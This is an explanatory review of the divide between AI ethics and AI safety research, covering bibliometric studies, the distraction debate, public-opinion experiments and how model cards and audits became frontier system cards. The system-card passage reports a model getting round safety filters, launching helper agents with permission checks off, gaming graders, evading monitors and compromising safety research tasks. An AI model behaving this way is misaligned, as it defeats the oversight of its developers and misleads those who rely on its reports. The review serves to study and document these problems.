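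A paper high on both engagement and integration is classed as "critical bridging", and one low on both as "disengagement". In "radical confrontation", which combines high engagement with low integration, a paper engages with the other side's view to reject it. In "compartmentalised coexistence", a paper includes both sets of concerns without discussing how the fields disagree.

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Only 163 fall into the other groups.

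| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confrontation, among papers that mention the other field | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Bridging, among papers that mention the other field | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the 95.4% in the first result could be ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on a faster way to find faults inside a neural network may ignore fairness because fairness has no bearing on it. Nobody has scored another pair of neighbouring fields to see what a normal figure would be.

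Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but the comparison rests on only 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 safety ones. Where each group publishes may explain some of the gap. FAccT welcomes social criticism, so a researcher can publish an attack on the assumptions behind AI safety there. A safety researcher with a low opinion of AI ethics is more likely to say so on a forum or social media, which the study doesn't cover.

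More safety papers than ethics papers bridge the two fields, 38 to 21, because safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. Among papers that mention the other field at all, the two groups bridge at nearly the same rate.

An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers, reading the full text of nearly all of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they revised some of their own scores in light of the model's reasons, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

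The check also covered only a small share of the papers classed as disengaged, which make up most of the total. Even if all 100 of the randomly chosen papers were classed correctly, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the study would have missed roughly 100 papers among the 3,373 in the group, more than all the bridging papers it found. The general picture would still hold, but the comparison between the fields might change.

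### What the counts can say about causes

Both studies use data from after the split, so their counts can describe the separation but can't show what started it. The papers in Roytburg and Miller's study start in 2020 and the ethics conferences in the other study start in 2018, but Crawford was already calling fears about advanced AI a distraction in 2016.

Roytburg and Miller nevertheless conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields work on overlapping topics. But two fields can share a topic and still want different research, even if their members meet often. For example, both communities study models that nobody can explain. Accountability researchers may want an explanation so that a rejected applicant can appeal, while safety researchers may want one so that engineers can catch a model deceiving them.

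Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write more cautiously that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main drivers of confrontation, but that their method can't test this. Kasirzadeh's own funding shows how hard it is to sort people by funder. She had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which sponsored FAccT in 2025, and she has served on FAccT's steering committee. She also works at Google DeepMind.

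A better test would follow people over time. A funder could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether the winners' topics and co-authors changed more over the next few years. The records from Humanity AI's open call, which closed to applications in October 2026, would suit such a study. If both groups went on to do similar work with similar people, that would suggest the grants mainly funded ideas the applicants already had.

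### A shared association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is an attempt to give the two communities a shared venue. Stuart Russell helped found it, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller published their study in the proceedings of the second conference, in 2026. They praised the association as a first act of unification but noted that its call for papers still tended to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks.

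They want it to hold joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. That goes further than inviting everyone to the same venue, which the other study suggests may not be enough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe coexistence, the largest of the three rare groups, as people sharing conferences and committees but talking past each other.

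## Why did the two communities come into open conflict, and is the distraction argument right?

Most researchers in the two communities ignored each other's work, so the open conflict came from fairly few people, who argued in magazines, open letters and interviews. It began in 2016 as a complaint about research priorities and turned bitter after 2020, as companies built large language models and their chief executives started to talk about extinction. The main accusation against the safety community has hardly changed. It is the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Experiments suggest that such talk does not consistently make the public worry less about them. Almost nobody has tested its effect on budgets and legislation, where the argument is more plausible.

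### Early disputes, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI that drew on four workshops, which Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo had helped to organise. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) recalled dozens of presentations on what machine learning could do, from spotting early skin cancer to cutting the energy costs of data centres. They argued that fears about the future effects of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

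Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) reprinted one of Crawford and Calo's examples. Researchers had used machine learning to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. The system worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. Someone had to know the hospital's rules to find the fault. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study those rules, and things like insurance policies, along with the software.

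A safety researcher might have picked the same example. A few months earlier, Amodei and colleagues had named badly curated training data as a cause of accidents. At that point the two sides were arguing mostly about emphasis.

The dispute became more personal in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. She had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the costs and biases of large language models. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her for writing it. Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation.

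The safety community had no part in that decision, but the decision added to a grievance that *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes. Some people who raised concerns about algorithmic harm suffered professionally for it, often at companies that now invest in the safety community's concerns, or at least profess to share them. They then watched members of that community gloat about how much press safety ideas were getting.

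In November 2022, weeks after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, Gebru published an essay in *WIRED* on effective altruism. She argued that the movement was promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety, because its wealthy supporters had funded both warnings about superintelligence and the companies racing to build it. Bankman-Fried, for example, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic.

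### Two letters and a summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harm to society.

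The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, and the paper's authors replied within days. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds when the harm came from identifiable companies that exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. They wanted laws requiring those companies to disclose how they built their systems and to answer for the results. They also called longtermism a dangerous ideology.

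The second letter, published in May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answers that anything people fear from a rogue AI is likely to happen much sooner through a "rogue human" who uses AI carelessly or maliciously.

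Other critics asked why AI companies would warn that their own products could end the world. Calo offered two reasons in an essay for Undark, though he thought most of the signatories were sincere. It costs a company much less to warn about a hypothetical threat than to fix errors and bias or make up for lost jobs. The warning is also good marketing, because it suggests that the technology is powerful enough to be worth buying. Some people asked why society couldn't deal with both kinds of risk, and he replied that "money and attention are finite".

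The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added a warning that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial said this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In an essay for *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and "Stochastic Parrots" co-author Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

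*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, notes that the question of existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, because the workers and communities most affected by AI had so little part in it. Some people in the industry disliked the agenda too, including Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and criticised the attention to doomsday scenarios.

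Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) defend the summit's focus in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They argue that international meetings deal with global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison is only partly convincing, since companies also sell biased software across borders.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Émile Torres traced the safety community's ideas much further back than effective altruism. Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that in 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they think grew out of shared traditions and assumptions. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and extropians were an optimistic, mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Cosmists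 hope to spread minds through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, are the community around the forum LessWrong. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres set out the full case in *First Monday* in April 2024, in the same issue as Ahmed's ethnography of AI safety. They connected the seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most of what people can. They also said companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

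Häggström argues that Torres's account implies nobody should trust safety researchers who want to slow AI development. On that account, they share their roots with the people who want to speed it up, and will join the race as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström had thought the idea absurd but found some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and went on competing. Until about 2022, talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites.

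Häggström still objects to how Gebru and Torres argue. For example, he says they cut short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023. Hinton had called a takeover by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says that omitting this last part makes Hinton sound indifferent to bias.

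Bristow and colleagues cite other critics of the acronym, who say that it lumps together distinct ideas. These critics also say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe.

The history in the TESCREAL account is partly right, since Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up advanced AI and effective altruists paid for much of the field. But Wiener's 1960 warning came long before most of these movements, and not all the researchers Ahmed interviewed belonged to them. The history also can't show whether a capable machine would resist correction, because people with bad reasons for a belief may still be right. The history is more useful to a regulator deciding whose assurances to trust. If a company's founders believe that superintelligence will bring utopia, the regulator has a reason to check their safety claims with someone who doesn't share that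 belief.

### The argument returns in 2026

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, dismissed that scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) and thought that constant attention to such fantasies had made matters worse. But he also defended Coxon against smears and was glad to hear what people inside the companies were thinking.

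Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had joined calls for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) was not much concerned with whether they meant it, because she thought talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid the harms people already knew about. She found the timing suspicious, because Americans of different political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story the AI industry had imposed. Bender had made a similar point to the BBC in May, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

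On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. The next day Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize, for what its foundation called "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Associated Press, *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*, 2026). In an interview on 1 October, Gebru said that executives market faulty systems as "superintelligent" and lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026). She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

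Voluntary standards that the companies themselves signed fit her description well. But fear of AI catastrophe also has powerful opponents. On 16 September an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of Trump over the Pentagon, captioned with a promise that America would never be "an effective altruist country". Catastrophe is therefore a risky subject for an industry that wants to please this government.

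The two communities' positions still overlap in places. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a near-term harm, but still ranks extinction as the greater risk. On the accountability side, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they took long-term risks seriously but that extreme predictions of either kind led to bad governance. Torres has moved further away, and announced in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that they were founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". Torres hopes to reach the young progressives elected to Congress that November.

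### What would count as distraction?

The distraction argument contains two claims. The first is that attention to extinction takes something away from work on present harms, and the second is that work on present harms matters more. The argument needs the second claim because moving attention to something more important is not distraction, as when a doctor leaves a patient with a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack.

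Häggström therefore thinks that much depends on whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now has called it a ghost story. If she is right, any money spent on it is wasted, even if the accountability community loses nothing, but if she is wrong, moving some money towards it may be sensible. So people who agree on all the budget figures could still disagree about whether anyone had been distracted.

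Evidence can show whether attention moves from one field to the other at all. Häggström imagines two neighbouring fields that together make up a larger one. If the larger field has a fixed amount of attention, one part can gain attention only if the other loses it. But a frightening story about one part may bring new attention to the whole field, and some of it may reach the other part.

Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI a month, 40 of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction make AI a bigger story, and a year later newspapers print 200 a month, 60 of them on present harms. A critic can point out that the share on present harms has fallen from 40% to 30%, and a safety researcher can point out that the number has risen by half. Neither comparison shows whether the warnings distracted from present harms, because that depends on how many articles on those harms would have appeared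 without the warnings. If ChatGPT's popularity alone would have raised the number to 80, the warnings reduced it by 20. If ChatGPT's popularity would have raised it only to 50, the warnings added 10.

### Public concern

The best evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

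Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening lines about AI, with one group reading about existential threat, one about immediate harms, and one about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

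As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have gone down.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
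| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck, and only the +0.18 clearly held up. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

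The −0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study was larger and didn't reproduce it. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around the third study's +0.11, which is consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. But the two results are further apart than chance would usually produce, and it isn't clear why. Each participant in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in the third rated all the statements.

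Häggström reports that an earlier experiment, Friedrich (2023), found more support for tackling AI ethics problems among people who had first read about AI safety concerns. Together these studies are fairly good evidence against the idea that a scary headline makes people forget about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of scary headlines, because participants read only a few short items once.

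The ratings also didn't force participants to choose, since anyone could give both kinds of risk a nine. Participants in the first two studies were also asked to rank outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the separate ratings. A foundation with one grant left, or a legislative committee with one free afternoon, has to choose. Few people make such choices, and lobbyists talk to them directly. A company could therefore change a bill without changing public opinion, and an experiment on newspaper readers would not detect it.

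*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Press coverage and money

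There is less evidence about the press. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarming coverage often takes up existential themes. This supports the first part of the critics' case, that the theme is prominent, but it doesn't show that other stories disappeared.

Erich Grunewald made the most direct attempt to check the distraction argument in December 2023. He looked at several signs of interest in present harms after the two open letters, including policy, Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations. In Häggström's reading, AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. Swoboda and colleagues say more cautiously that interest grew or held steady.

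Both readings are limited, as Häggström himself says, because too much else changed in 2023 to say what caused the increase. ChatGPT had just made AI a daily subject for hundreds of millions of people, which would have raised interest in AI's faults anyway. Grunewald also published on LessWrong, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Researchers with less at stake should repeat the work, though these ties are no reason to reject the numbers.

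The donation figures don't show a loss either. Foundations committed $500 million to Humanity AI after more than two years of headlines about extinction, though only part of that money will reach the accountability community.

Company budgets are a better place to look for displacement, because a fairness team and a team working on dangerous capabilities may report to the same executive. Calo mentions that technology companies had recently laid off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff and that investors had rewarded them for it. But companies also lay off staff to save money, and he doesn't connect the layoffs to talk of extinction. Headcounts by team from before and after 2023 would help settle whether displacement occurred.

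Calo also predicted that action on extinction risk would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Many of these did follow, but California has since imposed legal duties on the developers of frontier models.

### Legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues divide the critics' argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages about the future, and laws aimed at future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether that talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

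Their evidence on laws comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. So at least one prominent politician heard the warnings about catastrophic risks and put present harms first. A year later he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, but that doesn't show distraction either unless it kept another bill from getting a hearing.

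Later events have weakened other parts of their case. They saw little sign that companies steer public debate towards future risks, and gave Google's quick apology for historically inaccurate pictures from its image generator as a counterexample. They also thought that frightening the public would be risky for a company because it invites regulation. Since then, three chief executives have publicly asked for a slowdown, citing existential risk, and within weeks the industry had signed up to voluntary rather than binding standards.

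That sequence doesn't prove that the warnings produced the weak standards. The same executives might have won weak standards by talking about jobs or competition with China. Swoboda and colleagues fairly point out that industries such as tobacco and energy dominated policy debates long before AI, usually by playing down risks.

One specific way distraction could happen is through legislation. A legislator who votes for a frontier-model law like California's can tell voters that she has dealt with AI, even though the law does nothing for applicants rejected by a small CV-scoring program. Researchers would have to check committee calendars and lobbying records to see whether bills on hiring software or algorithms that detect benefit fraud stalled where frontier bills advanced. The studies cited here don't include such a comparison.

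Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that governments should first address surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, because doing so would also lower the long-term risks. This version of the argument doesn't depend on displacement. Swoboda and colleagues agree that rules for current harms may help with future ones, but they note that removing bias and toxic language from training data might do nothing about a model that resists control.

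### Two camps or several?

Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethicists, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of diverting attention. Safety researchers rarely complained about work on bias, but the demand that they stop talking about extinction annoyed them.

He suspects that ethicists lack good arguments against existential risk, since they seldom offer any, and he speculates about psychological reasons why they dismiss it. One is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. This is the weakest part of his essay, as he half admits. Bristow and colleagues list several real arguments from the ethics side, such as that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence and draw bad analogies with nuclear weapons.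 A simpler possible explanation for the imbalance in complaints is that people who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are losing money and influence complain more than people who are gaining them.

Bristow and colleagues think that describing the two communities as opposing camps is itself harmful. When people sort themselves into camps, each side loses its "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because it is unexpected. For example, a law on biased hiring software would look less partisan if a researcher known for work on the risk of human extinction from AI supported it. Bristow and colleagues also find that both communities support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously.

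The binary isn't entirely false, though. Bristow and colleagues themselves list real differences between the camps, and they think the deepest may be over how likely AI that nobody can control is. Safety researchers generally think such systems will be possible if the technology keeps developing, while their critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues say this disagreement also affects whether people assume good faith, which helps to explain the bitterness. To someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, an executive who warns about it seems deluded or dishonest, and an academic who agrees with him seems complicit.

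A third camp, the accelerationists, fears that regulation will hold AI back. Häggström points out that people have proposed all three ways of pairing the camps. In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, argued alongside the accelerationist Yann LeCun that AI posed no existential risk. Torres groups the safety community with the accelerationists. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, for a reason he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In December 2022, users were getting ChatGPT to produce racist slurs and instructions for making drugs, against OpenAI's wishes. Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because the companies don't know how to control their systems.

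## Which accountability tools carried over to frontier models?

Frontier developers adopted the accountability community's documentation and its practice of testing systems against stated criteria. They mostly left out error rates for different groups, and they gave people harmed by a system no new way to challenge it. Transparency was fairly easy to share because both communities already wanted it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that it is one of the core concerns the two fields share. But a tool designed for a face classifier has to serve a different purpose for a model that can write software exploits, and each tool lost something when developers adapted it.

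### Datasheets and model cards

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar documents for the datasets used to train and test models. It lists questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

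In a datasheet, creators first explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it. Under composition, they describe what it contains, whether it is a representative sample, and any known errors. If the data is about people, they list the subgroups and each one's share. Under collection, they state who gathered the data and what they were paid, whether the people in it knew and consented, and whether those people can withdraw their consent. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and didn't want software to answer them, because they hoped creators would change their plans as they wrote.

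Datasheets take a lot of work to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, one of them the COMPAS records, but writing one for every dataset wasn't feasible, so the paper uses shorter "data briefs" instead.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a matching document of one or two pages for the trained model. It has nine sections, the first of which gives the model's maker, date, version and type, and an address for complaints. The second lists intended uses and uses to avoid. The third, "Factors", covers whatever might change the model's performance, such as the groups of people it is used on, the camera or the lighting. The next three cover metrics, test data and training data. The seventh reports results for each group and for combinations of groups, and the last two cover ethical considerations and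 caveats.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. The first describes a smile detector that was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups that way. The second compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The earlier version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. A buyer could learn about these errors from the cards before using either product.

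Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might keep its training data secret, but asked it to disclose at least the distribution of groups in the data. They also warned that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. The format spread anyway. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for model cards and datasheets, and the adoption of model cards by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

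### A system card from 2026

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has about 210 pages. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users and blocks less.

| Section of a model card | What Anthropic's card has in its place |
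|---|---|
| Model details | Names, date, knowledge cutoff and differences in safeguards, but no size or architecture in the introduction |
| Intended use | A link to a separate policy on prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Factors | Mostly product settings, such as safeguards on or off |
| Metrics | A different measure for each test, often with a margin of error |
| Test data | Public benchmarks and Anthropic's own tests |
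| Training data | A short description of the kinds of source and the filtering |
| Results by group | One bias benchmark, pooled across groups |
| Ethical considerations | Chapters on harmful requests, misuse of agents, alignment and the model's welfare |
| Caveats | Spread through the chapters, with a section on how reliable the alignment tests are |

The longest chapter is on alignment, at 49 pages. Capabilities take up 40 pages, and tests for catastrophic risks under Anthropic's frontier safety framework take up 31. The alignment chapter covers behavior that Mitchell and colleagues had no reason to plan for in 2018, since a smile detector can't mislead its users, exploit faults in its training tasks or complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored inside the company, the model worked around safety filters or started helper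 agents with their permission checks turned off.

The card also covers some present harms in detail. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time through the developer interface and 94% of the time in Anthropic's own app, where standing instructions steer it. Model cards were meant to give this kind of information, which someone planning a counselling product needs.

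The description of training data, by contrast, is less than a page long. Anthropic used a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the rest. The closest the description comes to answering the datasheet's question about consent is that Anthropic's web crawler obeys site owners who refuse copying. This lets the owner of a forum refuse, but not the people who posted there. In a later section called "training data review", Anthropic instead checks whether training taught the model to cheat or to write for its grader.

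Nobody could answer fifty questions about each source in a sizeable part of the web, but a developer could still disclose more about its training data without listing every document. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators different levels of information. At the lowest level, a developer would list the topics and sources it excluded and the dual-use topics it included. At a higher level, it would add the share of text in each language and the split between real and generated text.

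Reporting of results by group has been reduced to a benchmark called BBQ, which asks questions about short invented scenes. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. The first version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The second adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember names. Mythos 5.1 answered every question of the first kind correctly and 89.9% of the second. Anthropic also reports a bias score, which is zero if the errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.03% on the first kind and −0.91% on the second.

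These figures combine results from questions about age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. If a model's errors leaned 6 points towards stereotypes about age and 6 points away from stereotypes about gender, with the same number of questions on each, its combined score would be zero. *Gender Shades* had found the same fault in companies' overall accuracy figures.

Other developers also treat discrimination as something to check with a benchmark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that mentions BBQ among public tests relevant to large-scale discrimination and manipulation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that reporting on bias has decreased over time and many developers report no social impact tests.

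The model card's other advantage was that people could read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review by a regular reader of these documents who admits to skipping parts of this one.

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because the tests need private methods or very large amounts of computing power. The researchers also found setbacks played down under reassuring headlines. For example, the British government's AI institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic did publish that result,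 so the complaint is about emphasis, which largely determines what people learn from a 319-page document. The researchers found similar problems in the other companies' cards, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors on some points.

### Audits inside the company

An algorithmic audit examines a system against stated criteria. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed one for a company's own staff to carry out before launch, borrowing from aviation, medical devices and finance. They argued that outside auditors usually examine a product after it has hurt someone, and can't see its training data or earlier versions.

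The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In scoping, the auditors ask who the booth could affect and how. In mapping, they interview the people building it and list the ways it could fail, such as ignoring customers who have autism or come from cultures where people smile less in photographs. They then collect the model card, the datasheet and other records, and may make the team write any that are missing.

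In testing, the auditors try to cause the failures on their list and rank each one by likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and agree on repairs. The company might retrain the detector on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional. It might cancel the project in Raji and colleagues' other example, software that screens reports of child abuse, because a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead.

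Anthropic's tests before release are an internal audit in this sense, but they use different standards. Raji and colleagues imagined a company checking its product against principles such as justice and privacy. Anthropic tests, among other things, whether the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could replace the company's own researchers. It concluded that the model could give meaningful help with such a weapon, so it kept the biological safeguards on the public version.

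Raji and colleagues also considered it essential to include independent experts and marginalised groups in the ethical review, because engineers can't see all their own assumptions. Anthropic consults outside experts, mostly about severe risks. It also uses its own models as judges. A version of Claude grades the answers on political even-handedness, and the alignment chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment. Models can grade far more answers than people could, but the judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

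Internal auditors work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues admit that this makes independence hard and warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management". Two of the paper's co-authors, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs at Google within about a year of presenting it. Both cases show how vulnerable such employees are, although neither dispute was about an audit of this kind.

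### Naming companies in public

*Gender Shades* was an external audit that didn't need the companies' permission. In December 2017 the researchers sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, withholding the other companies' names from each, and in February 2018 they published them with all three names. They borrowed the notice period from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw before telling the public.

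*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190.

| Gap in error rate between the best- and worst-served groups | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

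Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, but this group still had the highest error rate at every company. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

Raji and Buolamwini think it mattered that the audit named several competitors, because none of them would want to be the last to improve. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. They had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so those companies may have been improving too. But nobody had given the companies the test photographs, so they couldn't have trained their products on them. The audit had no legal force, yet all three companies it targeted improved greatly soon after it.

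### Who evaluates frontier models

Outside groups usually evaluate frontier models at the developer's invitation. For Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic worked with METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can act on their own.

| | *Gender Shades*, 2017–18 | METR's test of Mythos 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Researchers chose the companies | Anthropic engaged METR |
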